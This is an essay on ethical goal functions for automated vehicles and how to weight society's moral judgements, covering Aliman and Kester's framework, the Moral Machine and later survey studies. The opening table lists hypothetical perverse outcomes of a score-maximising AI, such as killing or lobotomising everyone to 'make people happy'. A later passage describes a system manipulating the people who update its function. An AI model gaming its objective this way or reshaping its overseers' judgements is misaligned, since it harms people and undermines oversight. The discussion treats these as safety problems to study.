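| Make us smile | Paralyses people's faces into permanent smiles |
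| Make us happy | Implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains |
| Make all people happy | Kills everyone, so that no unhappy people remain |
| Make all people happy | Lobotomises everyone by force |
| Make all people flourish | Kills everyone |
| Make all people flourish | Kills people in secret until the few who remain, knowing nothing of it, all flourish |

The cases are about systems that maximise a score. A chatbot today would interpret "make us smile" correctly, but interpreting a goal correctly doesn't change the score that such a system maximises.

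Aliman and Kester find two separate faults, one of which is a badly chosen goal. Smiling is only a sign of happiness, which is itself only part of well-being. They suggest using a psychological measure such as PERMA, which combines positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. People with paralysed faces, electrodes or lobotomies would be unlikely to do well on all five. The choice of measure matters, because a person with an electrode might score very highly on another measure Aliman and Kester mention, subjective well-being, which combines frequent pleasant feelings, infrequent unpleasant ones and satisfaction with life.

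A better measure of well-being doesn't prevent the killings. If nobody is left, "all people flourish" is true only because there is nobody who fails to flourish. In the version where the killings are secret, the survivors really are flourishing. Aliman and Kester blame what they call the perspectival fallacy of utility assignment. The people who write the function score the final state as if they were remote observers, leaving out their own reaction to how the world got there. When they then call the result "perverse", they are expressing the reaction they left out. If the function had included how present people feel about a plan for mass killing, the plan would have scored very low.

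This diagnosis is only partly right, because a function of outcomes can also reject the killings if it counts the deaths as losses. Suppose nine people each have a well-being of 5 and a tenth person has 9. Killing the nine raises the average from 5.4 to 9 but cuts the total from 54 to 9, so maximising the total gives no reason to kill them.

Maximising total well-being has a similar problem. richard_ngo (2019), in *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, recounts a case by Simon Knutsson in which someone can kill every human and replace them with new beings, slightly increasing total well-being. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right. *Repugnance and replacement* attributes the same implication to many other outcome-based theories, but not to presentism, which gives weight only to people who exist now. Designers could therefore rule out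 both replacement and secret killing by assigning a very large penalty to the death of any living person, without needing to model anyone's mental state.

One advantage of Aliman and Kester's approach over such a fix is that people who examine a whole plan can object to something no designer thought to list. But this protects them only from the plans they examine. A working system scores all its other plans with the weighted sum, so a horrifying feature that changes none of the listed parameters does not affect the plan's score. The practical version can therefore fail in the same way as a function of outcomes, though a longer list should make this rarer.

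### The scientific premises

Aliman and Kester support their choice of input with two results from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, and two theories from psychology.

The first result is the law of requisite variety, from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. Suppose a doctor has two drugs for six diseases, and neither drug has the same effect on any two of the diseases. The doctor must give one of the drugs for at least three diseases, so there will be at least three different results, whatever the doctor prescribes. In general, a regulator with too few responses cannot hold the results steady. The law follows from counting, so it still holds.

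Aliman and Kester apply it to an attacker who looks for situations that the goal function scores wrongly. If the function leaves out a feature that affects people's judgements, the attacker can find two situations that differ only in that feature. The function gives both the same score, so it must be wrong about at least one. Braking in the lane and mounting the empty pavement are such a pair. This is a good argument for including more than injuries, but it doesn't show which features to add, and a new feature with a bad weight gives the attacker another weakness to exploit.

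They also conclude that a function without parameters for feelings may lack the variety it needs, because feelings enter into every moral judgement, but this doesn't follow. If everyone recoils when a car passes within inches of a pram, engineers can include the distance and leave out the recoil. A separate term for feelings helps only when judgements of the same transition vary with the perceiver's feelings. Some of that variation may reflect real moral disagreement, but some of it comes from mood, and few societies would want a car's behaviour to depend on the moods of the people surveyed.

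The other result is the good regulator theorem. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ashby announced a proof that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Aliman and Kester infer that a function must model people's moral intuitions to avoid violating them.

Conant and Ashby's theorem is much weaker than their slogan. They showed that, among regulators that respond to a system's state and keep the results as predictable as possible, the simplest always responds to a given state in the same way. By "model" they meant only this mapping from states to responses, so a device that responds identically to every state would count as a model if no other responses worked better. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, criticised this minimal definition in 2021 and proved a stronger version of the theorem, in which the regulator has to store information about the system and use it later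 for a range of tasks.

Neither version helps much here, because both assume a standard of success and state what a regulator needs to meet it, whereas a goal function is itself the standard. Aliman and Kester don't need the theorem anyway, since a function that never violates people's intuitions has to agree with those intuitions, a point Aliman and Kester themselves call trivial.

The symbols B_x, P_x and E_x come from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion. On this theory, the brain builds thoughts, emotions and moral judgements from the same ingredients: bodily signals, information from the senses and past experience. Like Barrett, neuroscientists widely reject the old picture of a primitive emotional brain beneath a rational one, with the two in conflict. Her own account of how emotions arise remains disputed, notably by researchers who think that evolution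 gave people a small set of distinct basic emotions. If she is right, moral judgements will vary from person to person and from day to day, but no theory of the brain can settle whether a machine should reproduce all that variation.

The last premise is the theory of dyadic morality, from the psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray. They propose that an act seems more immoral the more clearly people see in it an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable patient (the one acted upon), and that people disagree about morality largely because they perceive harm differently. In one study, how quickly people called an act immoral predicted how quickly they called it harmful. This fits the theory but does not show that perceiving harm causes the moral judgement. Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists argue that people also care about loyalty, authority and purity for their own sake.

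Aliman and Kester have since come to rely less on the theory. In their 2022 chapter, they set it beside a rival account that does not limit moral judgement to harm. Both accounts make judgements depend on more than the final state, so the case for scoring more than outcomes is the same whichever account is correct. It needs only evidence that people care about who acted and what they did.

### What people judge in traffic

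Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) provide such evidence in *Goodness behind a wheel*. They tested the agent-deed-consequence model, in which people judge a situation by the character of the person acting, the act itself and its results. One of the researchers, Veljko Dubljević, had helped develop the model.

They wrote short stories about minor traffic incidents and varied each of the three components independently. In one story, a caring or abusive parent rushing a child to school reaches a yellow light. The parent either stops or speeds up to beat the red, and the child either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor collision. Participants rated how morally acceptable the driver's conduct was, from 1 to 10.

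In the first experiment, 457 professional ethicists each judged two stories. About half read the stories, and the others watched them as computer-generated video clips. In the second, 146 students each judged 15 clips on a 360-degree screen. The table shows how much the average rating changed when each component was good rather than bad. The students gave separate ratings for themselves and for society, and the table uses their ratings for themselves.

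| | Ethicists, text | Ethicists, video | Students, immersive video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good driver | +1.06 | +3.72 | +3.27 |
| Rule kept | −1.37 | +1.66 | +0.88 |
| No collision | +1.97 | +0.13 | +0.73 |

Every difference is statistically significant except the effect of a collision on the ratings of ethicists who watched videos, so a function that scored only collisions would have missed nearly everything that affected those ratings. The weight that ethicists gave to a collision also didn't vary detectably with whether they leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only results matter.

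The results are harder to use as weights. Ethicists who read the stories found drivers who broke a rule more acceptable than drivers who kept it, and Cecchini and colleagues have no compelling explanation. They also acknowledge that they made the drivers' characters extreme. In the other story the ethicists judged, a man was violent to a stray dog, which may well distract people from minor damage to a car.

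The driver's character had the biggest effect, but it matters least when a car chooses a manoeuvre. Suppose a bad driver lowers the score of every manoeuvre by 3 points. The gap between braking and swerving stays the same, so the car makes the same choice. Character can change the decision only if it affects some manoeuvres more than others. Cecchini and colleagues considered only human drivers, but they suggest that an automated car could show something like good character in how it accelerates, brakes and gives way at junctions. A designer could treat all of these as features of the action.

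The format also changed what people cared about, but not in a consistent direction. The ethicists gave outcomes less weight when they watched a video than when they read a text. *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) found roughly the opposite effect when comparing 3D animations with simple drawings. People who saw the animations gave more priority to physical damage and less to preserving the car. Participants in the first study judged how acceptable a driver's conduct was, while those in the second judged what an automated car should do. Together, the studies suggest that people care about more than outcomes, but they don't establish how much the other considerations matter.

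### Uninformed, manipulated and prejudiced perceivers

A function that depends on perceivers can fail when they are badly placed to judge. The survivors of the secret killing would give their world an excellent score because they don't know about the victims. Aliman and Kester avoid this by relying on the people who write the function beforehand and consider the whole plan. This protection works only if someone shows those people everything that matters. In practice, a developer or the system itself would have to predict the transition and describe it, and if the description left out the victims, the plan would get a good score.

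A system could also raise its scores by changing the perceivers, since their memories and feelings are part of the equation. For example, it might show people soothing films of cars on pavements until they stopped minding. Aliman and Kester partly guard against this by holding each perceiver's body, experience and surroundings fixed while that person assigns scores, so a function based on current judgements gives no credit for approval that the system manufactures later. People today would probably also give brainwashing a low score. But society then updates the function, and the system may already have influenced the people who update it. This could happen without any scheming, because people will get used to cars mounting the kerb if it happens often.

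Prejudice is harder to deal with. If perceivers care less about an injured pedestrian who belongs to a minority they dislike, a faithful U_x will give the injury less weight. The simulations that Aliman and Kester propose may improve people's predictions of their own feelings, but won't help with a bigot who already predicts them accurately. In the 2022 chapter, they acknowledge other distortions. People consider similar crashes more severe when the car was driving itself, for example, and may judge an event with more detachment when they read about it in a second language. They want the framework to flag formal inconsistencies, but a prejudice can be consistent. Their proposal to add legal rules as constraints on the function is a better safeguard. A ban on discrimination would work whatever the perceivers felt, because it doesn't come from their scores.

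A more general doubt applies to everyone's moral judgements, even those of careful and decent people. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, evolution shaped moral beliefs because they helped people survive and reproduce, which gives no reason to think them true. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad examine how such arguments affect the main technical approaches to alignment. They favour a "parliamentary" approach, which gives weight to several moral views. The doubt is especially serious for Aliman and Kester, because they describe moral judgement as the work of a brain that evolved to anticipate the body's needs. They need a further reason to let those judgements govern a machine.

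### A preference for the status quo

Aliman and Kester give an example in which the starting point reverses people's judgement. A policy could lead either to 10 billion people with very good lives or to 10,000 billion people whose lives are barely acceptable. Most people today would choose the smaller population. But if the larger population already existed, getting to the smaller one might mean that nearly everybody died out or that someone killed them, and the people living then would find that repugnant. A function of transitions can represent both judgements. (Aliman and Kester also use this feature to argue that their functions escape certain impossibility theorems.)

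The deaths are a real harm caused by moving from one population to the other, so counting them doesn't bias the function towards the status quo. But when the function includes x, mere familiarity can count as well. In a society that keeps slaves, free people who have lived with slavery all their lives may find abolition alarming and give it a low score. If enslaved people aren't among the perceivers, nothing in the function offsets this. The problem comes from relying on present perceivers. A function U(s, a, s′) without the x would still score transitions, so it could count deaths along the way and give no weight to the discomfort of change.

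Regular updates create the opposite danger. Each generation may approve of the next small step, until the function permits something that would have horrified the first generation. Neither the people who began the process nor those who will live with its results can vote on the later steps.

In the 2022 chapter, Aliman and Kester base their reply on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that all knowledge is fallible. They argue that no starting point can be proved right, so a society should choose a reasonable, well-tried one and design the function to be updated. They also suggest running rival functions against each other in simulations, so that people can test their values and perhaps discover better ones.

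This is a good answer to the worry that a society will lock in its present mistakes. It helps less in telling whether a change is an improvement, because the perceivers are again the judges. Checking a function against its measured effect on well-being, as Aliman and Kester suggested earlier, would provide some independent evidence. If abolition made enslaved people's lives far better, a function that scored it badly would fail the check. But the check works only if the people running it make the moral decision to count enslaved people's well-being.

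### Is the framework non-normative?

A normative theory prescribes what people ought to do, whereas Aliman and Kester claim that their framework is only descriptive. This claim is clearest in the 2022 chapter, where they look for the smallest set of elements that can accommodate the moral theories a society might want to use. They settle on four: perceiver, agent, action and patient. Virtue ethics focuses on the agent's character, deontology on the action and utilitarianism on the consequences for the patient. Some other traditions, such as care ethics, also give weight to the perceiver's point of view.

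At the kerb, the agent is the car, the action is braking or swerving, and the patients are the cyclist and anyone on the pavement. The perceiver is the member of the public whose judgement counts. The scheme states explicitly who is acting and who is affected, which (s, a, s′) leaves implicit in the description of the states. Aliman and Kester call it an empty scaffold. Users or legislators decide which parameters to fill in under each heading, and they can leave a heading blank.

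An empty form of this kind is nearly neutral, but it excludes one of the theories it is meant to hold. The same chapter flags classical utilitarian functions as a safety problem and rules out conventional utility functions for AI deployed at large scale. Someone who believes that only outcomes matter is therefore not allowed to fill in the form to match that belief. There may be good reasons for this restriction, but it still limits which moral views a machine can act on.

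Later work on driving specifies much more of the function. Gros (2024) gives priority to minimising harm and draws on four principles from medical ethics: respecting autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and being just. Gros still calls the framework non-normative because society defines the attributes and weights, but the principle that society should decide these is itself normative.

Gros and colleagues likewise call the framework non-normative but say their participants make "normative judgments" about what an automated car should do. They chose a detached, third-person viewpoint to encourage impartiality, although Aliman and Kester had attributed the perspectival fallacy to treating people as remote observers. The two positions are compatible if observers can be impartial about whose interests are at stake and still react to how an outcome came about. But the researchers have then imposed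 a reasonable standard, impartiality, on people's judgements.

A psychologist who reports that 70 per cent of people would let a car mount the kerb is describing their views, but an engineer who programs the car to do it needs a reason why those views should decide what happens to the pedestrian. The reason could be democratic consent, or that any other source of weights would be less accountable. Both are normative arguments, and the people who deploy the function will have to make them.

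## Choosing the attributes and collecting society's judgements

The utility function depends only on the attributes on its list, so somebody has to include traffic rules before anyone can ask the public how much breaking one should count against the car at the kerb.

In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed procedure for making the list of attributes. They took candidate attributes from medical ethics and moral psychology, asked 100 people how relevant each one was, and let them add any that were missing.

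### From the hospital to the road

Doctors have long had to decide who gets a scarce treatment. A hospital with one dose of a drug for a child and an adult faces much the same problem as a car that can avoid only one of two pedestrians. Medical ethicists weigh the harm a patient would suffer untreated against the cost and risk of the treatment, and also consider fairness. On the road, delay and damage to the car take the place of the treatment's cost. Some ethicists give a lower priority to patients who brought an illness on themselves, and the equivalent is a pedestrian who steps out without looking. According to the "fair innings" argument, everyone is entitled to a certain number of years of life, so a person who has already had them has a weaker claim.

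Gros and colleagues arranged the candidates in five levels. The first level, taken from dyadic morality, separates the patient, the action and the agent. The second separates utility, fairness and cost. The attributes are at level 4, and level 5 contains observable facts such as age or profession. For example, one branch goes from the patient to utility, harm, psychological harm and finally the victim's family status, which is included because a parent's death also hurts the children.

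They collect scores at level 4 because a fact can matter for several reasons. People might want a car to spare a child because the child is less able to jump clear, or because the child has had fewer years of life. A survey that records only the preference for children doesn't show which reason people have, but how the car should treat others depends on it. A frail 85-year-old deserves as much protection as the child if the reason is vulnerability, but less than anyone younger if the reason is years lived.

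A weighted sum may count the same fact more than once. A six-year-old pedestrian's age, for example, could raise the total through vulnerability, fair innings and the parents' grief. This is correct if people see these as three separate reasons to protect the child, but it exaggerates their concern if the questionnaire lists a single reason under three names.

### Testing the list

To test the list, Gros and colleagues chose 11 facts and wrote two scenarios for each, one life-threatening and one from ordinary driving. In one of the life-threatening scenarios, an empty car with failed brakes approaches a crossing where a supermarket cashier and a lawyer are walking. Participants rated how relevant every attribute was to the car's decision, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"), and explained their answers. Each attribute's score is its highest average rating in any scenario that involves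 it, because the aim was to find out whether it ever matters.

| Attribute | Life-threatening scenarios | Ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Perceived vulnerability | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| Pedestrian's own responsibility | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| Fair innings | 3.08 | 2.59 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Choosing by lottery | 2.39 | 2.03 |
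| Preserving the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

Gros and colleagues highlight differences between the columns in physical harm, psychological harm, legality and preserving the car. They suggest that the weights in a goal function may therefore have to change with the level of danger. They may be right, but fixed weights could produce the same ratings. A dented bumper costs the same to repair whether or not a life is at stake. It looks irrelevant only beside a death, which would already outweigh it in a function with constant weights. To find out whether the weights change, researchers have to make people trade one attribute against another, which relevance ratings don't require.

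Participants split almost evenly on whether the list was complete. The most common complaint was that it ignored the car's surroundings, so Gros and colleagues added environmental harm, which covers damage to property, nature and animals. They also added energy efficiency.

For the choice experiment that followed, Gros and colleagues cut the list to six attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, moral responsibility, fair innings, legality and environmental harm. They say the first five consistently ranked as most relevant, but that is hard to reconcile with the table, where perceived vulnerability, which they left out, came third in both columns. The definition of legality also became less clear. In the first study, legality referred to the car's own action, but the later paper defines it as whether "the individual's behaviour" broke traffic law, which seems to mean the pedestrian's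 behaviour. A car deciding whether to mount a kerb has to take into account the legality of its own action.

The six attributes also leave out arrival time. If a function counts only harms and broken rules, no car can score better than one that stays parked. In a related questionnaire, the researchers reminded participants that the car will never move if arrival time never matters. The six attributes can rank manoeuvres in an emergency, but the function needs something else to make driving score better than staying parked.

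### Who should answer

Gros and colleagues call the people who judge the scenarios "experiencers", and want a legislature or another governing body to appoint them to represent society. Their own experiencers were students and university staff, none over 34, recruited on campus and paid 10 euros each. This sample is good enough for testing a questionnaire, and Gros and colleagues draw no conclusions from it about which attributes a real car should use.

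Listing the attributes and setting their weights require different kinds of sample. Variety matters most for the list, because one person is enough to add a point that others would miss. A blind pedestrian, for example, might point out that a quiet electric car gives no warning when it comes onto the pavement. A representative sample of 100 may well include nobody who would think of this, so researchers should seek out blind people, wheelchair users, cyclists and parents. The weights have to come from a sample that resembles the society the car will act for.

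Even a representative sample may treat affected groups unfairly. If a car mounts the kerb to keep traffic moving, its passengers benefit while people on the pavement bear the risk. A society where most people drive could set the weights in drivers' favour, and a perfectly conducted survey would still record them. Counting pedestrians' answers more heavily would help, but how much more is a moral question that sampling methods can't settle.

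Alternatively, Aliman and Kester would allow a panel of experts, for example from the legislature, to write the function on society's behalf, aiming for what everybody together would have written. Experts notice things that students considering brake failures may not. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) reports interviews with specialists in automated vehicles about routine problems such as overtaking a cyclist. The specialists consistently put safety first but were flexible about rules, and they also considered efficiency, comfort and public acceptance.

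Knowing a lot about cars doesn't give anyone special authority to decide how much delay is worth accepting to spare a cyclist a small risk. Experts are better qualified to check the survey questions. According to AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make 'Moral' Decisions*, one team tested its traffic scenarios on 274 people with advanced degrees in philosophy, whom it expected to be the most detail-oriented critics. If a panel of experts does write the function, a public survey can at least show where the panel's judgement differs from everyone else's.

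### The Moral Machine and its critics

The best-known attempt to ask everyone was an online game. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each session, players saw 13 accidents in which a car could stay on course or swerve, with different victims, and clicked on the outcome they found preferable. The accidents varied in nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally.

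The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one. Among the 492,921 players who answered questions about themselves, no group defined by age, education, sex, income, politics or religion reversed any of the nine average preferences.

Countries differed more, mainly in how strong each preference was. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. In countries with a stronger rule of law, people were more inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed legally. A weight estimated in one country may therefore misrepresent people's preferences in another.

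With so many decisions, the statistical error in the preference for the young is only 0.08 percentage points. But the estimate describes only people who chose to visit the website, and more visitors of the same kind would not make the sample representative of their countries.

Gros and colleagues object that the game didn't record why people chose as they did or let them add their own considerations. Other critics doubt that such dilemmas can guide a car at all, because real cars have more than two options, can't predict with certainty who will die and usually can't distinguish an executive from a homeless person. The letter to *Nature* by Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) is titled *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*.

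*Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou et al., 2023) tested how much the format of a dilemma affects people's answers. 406 participants saw eight dilemmas in which a car could swerve, sparing pedestrians but endangering its passengers, or continue. They could also answer "no preference", and about half had only 15 seconds to respond. Participants chose swerving in 62.5 per cent of cases, continuing in 18.6 and "no preference" in 18.9. Those under time pressure chose swerving slightly more often, in 64 per cent of cases against 61. Whether the pictures showed the scene from the position of a passenger, a pedestrian or an onlooker made no detectable difference.

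Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that forced-choice surveys can't be trusted to set policy, but their results are less damaging than that conclusion suggests. The effect of time pressure is small and barely significant, and their participants shared the Moral Machine players' preferences for saving more people and people who obey the law. Forced choices can also capture indifference, since people who don't mind either way will pick at random, which brings the options' estimated utilities closer together. The serious problem is that someone may also answer "no preference" because they think a car must never choose between lives, and a forced choice counts their refusal as a vote for one of the options.

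Researchers can avoid some of the other problems by asking about ordinary driving. In one of Gros and colleagues' scenarios, a car drives down a narrow one-way street with a pedestrian on each pavement, one of them in a wheelchair, and has to choose how far to keep from each. Neither pedestrian is about to die, but the car's position divides a small risk between them. Such decisions arise on every trip, and a camera can recognise a wheelchair.

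### Drawings, films and headsets

To study presentation, Gros and colleagues showed 103 people black-and-white drawings of the scenarios and 101 people 3D colour animations. Both groups also read a short description. Most participants were students, and the researchers tested the two groups about a year apart.

In ordinary driving, the average relevance score for preserving the car fell from 3.8 with drawings to 3.1 with animations, while the score for physical damage rose from 3.58 to 3.77. In life-threatening scenarios, the score for the pedestrian's own responsibility rose from 3.12 to 3.55. Perceived vulnerability and social status also scored higher with animations in both kinds of scenario.

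Gros and colleagues interpret this as a more utilitarian response, one more concerned with reducing harm. The rise in the relevance of physical damage fits that interpretation, but blaming a careless pedestrian has little to do with minimising harm. Every attribute that changed significantly went up, except preserving the car, so the animations may simply have made people rate most attributes as more relevant.

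The animations may also have changed what people thought was happening. With drawings, 60 per cent of answers correctly identified the ordinary scenarios as non-critical, but with animations only 50 per cent did. Someone who believes that a pedestrian is in serious danger will care less about the car's paintwork, even if their values haven't changed. But viewers of the animations considered 75 per cent of the scenarios relevant to automated driving, compared with 62 per cent for drawings, and more of them thought the list of attributes was complete.

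Gros and colleagues acknowledge that the cause of these differences is uncertain, because the formats differed in movement, colour, depth and detail all at once. The people who saw drawings also appear to be largely the same sample as in the methodology study, since their ages and scores match almost exactly. The two papers therefore provide less independent evidence than they seem to.

In the doctoral thesis that followed, Gros brings together experiments with text, images and 3D video, and concludes that people's priorities shift from one situation to another and that immersive formats make them focus more on outcomes. But Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, compared virtual reality with text surveys and found that moral decisions in traffic dilemmas did not depend strongly on the method. Since the ethicists described earlier gave outcomes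 less weight when they watched videos, nobody can yet predict which way a new format will shift people's answers.

### Experiencing the future in advance

Aliman and Kester want to go beyond pictures and let people live through a future before society commits to it. In the abstract of their paper on preemptive simulations, Aliman and Kester describe this as access to "a simulated first-person experience of future states of the world". While people are in the simulation, researchers would track how pleasant or unpleasant they feel at each moment, then add up the results:

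U_AS(s, a, s′) ≈ Σₙ ∫ Iₙ(t) dt, with t running from t₀ to T

Here Iₙ(t) is how pleasant person n's experience is at time t, and t₀ and T are the start and end of the simulation. The integral is the area under that person's curve, with unpleasant moments counting as negative, and the sum runs over all N participants. AS stands for "artificially simulated".

Suppose two people spend 60 seconds in a simulation of the car mounting the kerb. One feels −4 for the ten seconds in which the car leaves the road and +1 for the other 50, which gives −40 + 50 = 10. The other feels mildly uneasy throughout, at −1, which gives −60. Their combined score is −50. The first person has the worst moment but the higher score, because ten seconds at −4 subtract less than 60 seconds at −1.

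The argument for simulation is that people predict their own feelings badly. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson gave four reasons for this in 2007. People imagine a future event by recalling the most memorable similar one, which is often untypical. They picture its main features and leave out the minor ones. They imagine its beginning, when feelings are strongest, and overlook how quickly they will get used to it. Their present state also affects their predictions, much as hungry shoppers buy too much food. Someone asked about cars on pavements may think of one terrifying near miss, although a typical encounter might be a slow car passing at a distance.

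Memory doesn't correct these errors, because it is also selective. In an experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, participants held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in slightly warmer water for 30 more seconds. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, which involved more pain but ended less painfully. Aliman and Kester's integral would rank the shorter trial higher, so its ranking can differ from people's choices even after they have had both experiences.

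A simulation should help most with the details people leave out, such as how fast the car is moving and how close it comes. But it can't reproduce months of getting used to such cars, and a participant's mood still affects the result. Reactions are also difficult to measure. Sweating and heart rate mainly show how agitated someone is, and delight can agitate a person as much as fear, so researchers would probably have to ask people to move a slider as they watch.

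The first-person view also conflicts with the impartial viewpoint that Gros and colleagues wanted, which is why they chose animations over virtual reality. A study could combine the two by having each participant experience the scene as the cyclist, the pedestrian and the passenger, then take off the headset and score the manoeuvre, treating their feelings as only one consideration.

### If framing changes the answer, which answer is society's?

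If drawings lead to one set of weights and animations to another, a sceptic could say that society has no view until a researcher chooses a format, and that the researcher therefore makes the decision.

Some of these differences are harmless, because a better format can give people information they need. If an animation shows that the car passes within inches of a pram, an answer based on it is better than one based on a drawing that leaves the distance unclear. Other differences come from misunderstanding, as when people classified an ordinary scene as dangerous in half their answers. Researchers can detect this by asking people what they think is happening, then redesign the scene before collecting any moral judgements.

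The answers may also be more stable than the statistical tests suggest. In the life-threatening scenarios, students ranked the ten attributes in the same order with drawings and animations, except that arrival time and social status swapped the last two places. But in ordinary driving, preserving the car fell from first place to sixth. A committee could therefore have some confidence in what the students thought relevant in an emergency, but should examine much more closely how they were asked about minor damage to the car.

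People may still answer two versions differently even when they understand both equally well. Researchers could show the same people both versions and ask them to settle the conflict. If they can't, researchers should report a range of weights. Engineers can then run the car's decisions with the weights at both ends of the range. The framing matters only where the decisions differ, such as when the car brakes with one set of weights and swerves with the other. The survey hasn't settled those cases, so a legislature has to decide them openly.

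### Does approval make something right?

Even a perfectly stable survey only measures what people approve of. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) points out that the game's players favoured saving more lives and protecting children, but also favoured fit and wealthy people over those who were old, overweight or homeless. If approval were enough to justify a choice, a car should run over a homeless person to spare a wealthy one. *The Immoral Machine* (2019) argues against the whole approach of finding out the public's moral preferences and programming cars to match them.

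Awad and colleagues don't go that far. They compare their results with the rules that a German government commission proposed in 2017, which prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age. They say policymakers need not follow the public's preference for sparing children, but should be ready to explain why and to face the anger when a car kills a child. Used this way, a survey predicts how people will react but doesn't settle what the car should do.

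An ethical goal function needs more than that, since its weights are supposed to come from people's judgements. One defence of using these judgements is that they are evidence about what is right. Moral philosophers also test their theories against what seems right in particular cases, and an opinion that many people hold after careful thought deserves some trust, but only if there is no better explanation for why they hold it. Prejudice is a better explanation for a preference for executives over homeless people, so that preference is not evidence about what is right, however many people share it.

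The other defence is political. People who disagree about what is right still have to share the roads, and somebody has to choose the weights. Letting those who bear the risks have a say is fairer than leaving the choice to a manufacturer, even if they choose badly. Voters can have the right to decide on a law and still pass an unjust one. This is a good reason to consult people, but not on every question. A majority's authority to set speed limits doesn't include deciding that a homeless person's life counts for less, and most democracies already prevent majorities from making such decisions.

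People also seem to accept such limits on themselves. When Gros and colleagues asked directly whether social status should matter, participants gave it the lowest score in both kinds of scenario, although Moral Machine players had favoured people of higher status when they had to choose. The two groups differed in age and nationality, so the contrast alone is weak evidence. But the same person could easily give both answers, one as a reaction to two pictures and the other as a view about what a car may take into account. The second is a better basis for a function meant to carry public authority.

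Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest concentrating on what people consider unacceptable, because society is unlikely ever to agree on what is right. A goal function built this way would start with the prohibitions, then use surveys to set the weights among the remaining options. In the kerb example, the law would forbid the car to consider whether the cyclist looks rich, and the public would help decide how much risk to a pedestrian is worth taking to save the cyclist's life. No survey, engineer or philosopher can prove that the public's answer is correct, but the goal function still requires a number for that trade-off.

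## Estimating the weights in a study of automated driving

In December 2025, Gros and colleagues published the first weights of this kind. They estimated the weights for their six attributes by asking 89 people at a Dutch university, mostly students, to choose between ways for a car to behave. They call the result a first step rather than a complete ethical engine for cars. But it is detailed enough for an outsider to work out what a car using it would do, and supporters claim this as one of the main advantages of explicit functions.

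### Twenty-four choices per person

Gros and colleagues used a discrete choice experiment. In these experiments, people choose between options that differ on a fixed list of attributes, and researchers infer from the choices how much weight people give each attribute. *Incorporating discrete choice experiments into long-term care insurance policy decisions*, a study from China, traces the method to the economist Kelvin Lancaster, who argued that a product or a state of affairs consists of characteristics. People reveal how much they value these characteristics when they give up some of one to get more of another. Health and environmental economists often use such experiments to value things that have no market price.

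Each of the six attributes had four levels. Physical harm, for example, ranged from none to death. Responsibility ranged from a person who had dashed into the road without looking to one who had been pushed. The examples for legality all concern the car's own manoeuvre, from obeying every rule to running a red light.

Software combined these levels into 30 scenarios, and each participant saw a random 24 of them. Each scenario described two actions the car could take, and participants could also choose no action. Gros and colleagues presented the scenarios as text because six attributes at once are hard to show in a picture.

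Twelve of the scenarios were "critical", meaning that both actions led to a severe injury or a death. In the other 18, both led to a minor injury or none. No scenario paired an action from one group with an action from the other, because the researchers expected that people would then always avoid the severe harm and ignore everything else. Ten people who tried out an early version were confused by deaths that caused nobody any distress, so in the critical scenarios distress was always moderate or severe.

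Two participants failed attention checks. The other 87 made 2,088 choices and took the "no action" option in only 72 of them (3.4 per cent). Tolmeijer and colleagues' participants, by contrast, had answered "no preference" in almost a fifth of cases. The two answers mean different things, because a car that takes no action still hits somebody. Gros and colleagues' model nevertheless gives "no action" the same utility in every scenario of a given type.

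### How choices become weights

Gros and colleagues used the multinomial logit described earlier to turn the choices into weights. An option's utility is V, the sum of the weights for its levels, plus a random term, ε, for everything else that affects the choice, such as a misread sentence or a consideration that isn't on the list. *Public preferences for preventative dental care*, another Chinese study, divides utility the same way. A computer then searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

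The logit formula also sets the unit of these utilities. A utility lead of 1 multiplies the odds of being chosen by e, about 2.7, so the unit depends on how random people's answers are. If the same people with the same values answered late at night and ε varied twice as much, every estimated weight would be half as large.

Gros and colleagues fitted one logit to the 837 critical choices and another to the 1,251 non-critical ones. They joined the two with a rule that comes first:

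- If one option is in the low-harm group (no injury or a minor one) and the other is in the high-harm group (severe injury or death), the car takes the low-harm option.
- If both are in the low-harm group, the car takes the one with the higher non-critical utility.
- If both are in the high-harm group, it takes the one with the higher critical utility.

These are the published weights. A dash marks a level that did not occur in that type of scenario.

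| Attribute | Level | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | None | – | 1.09 |
| | Minor injury | – | −0.03 |
| | Severe injury | 0.45 | – |
| | Death | −0.70 | – |
| Psychological harm | None | – | 0.02 |
| | Low distress | – | −0.19 |
| | Moderate distress | −0.99 | −0.53 |
| | Severe trauma | −1.54 | −1.99 |
| Victim's responsibility | Full | 0 | −0.23 |
| | Partial | −1.40 | −0.34 |
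| | None (on a crossing) | −1.89 | −0.72 |
| | None (pushed) | −1.47 | −0.91 |
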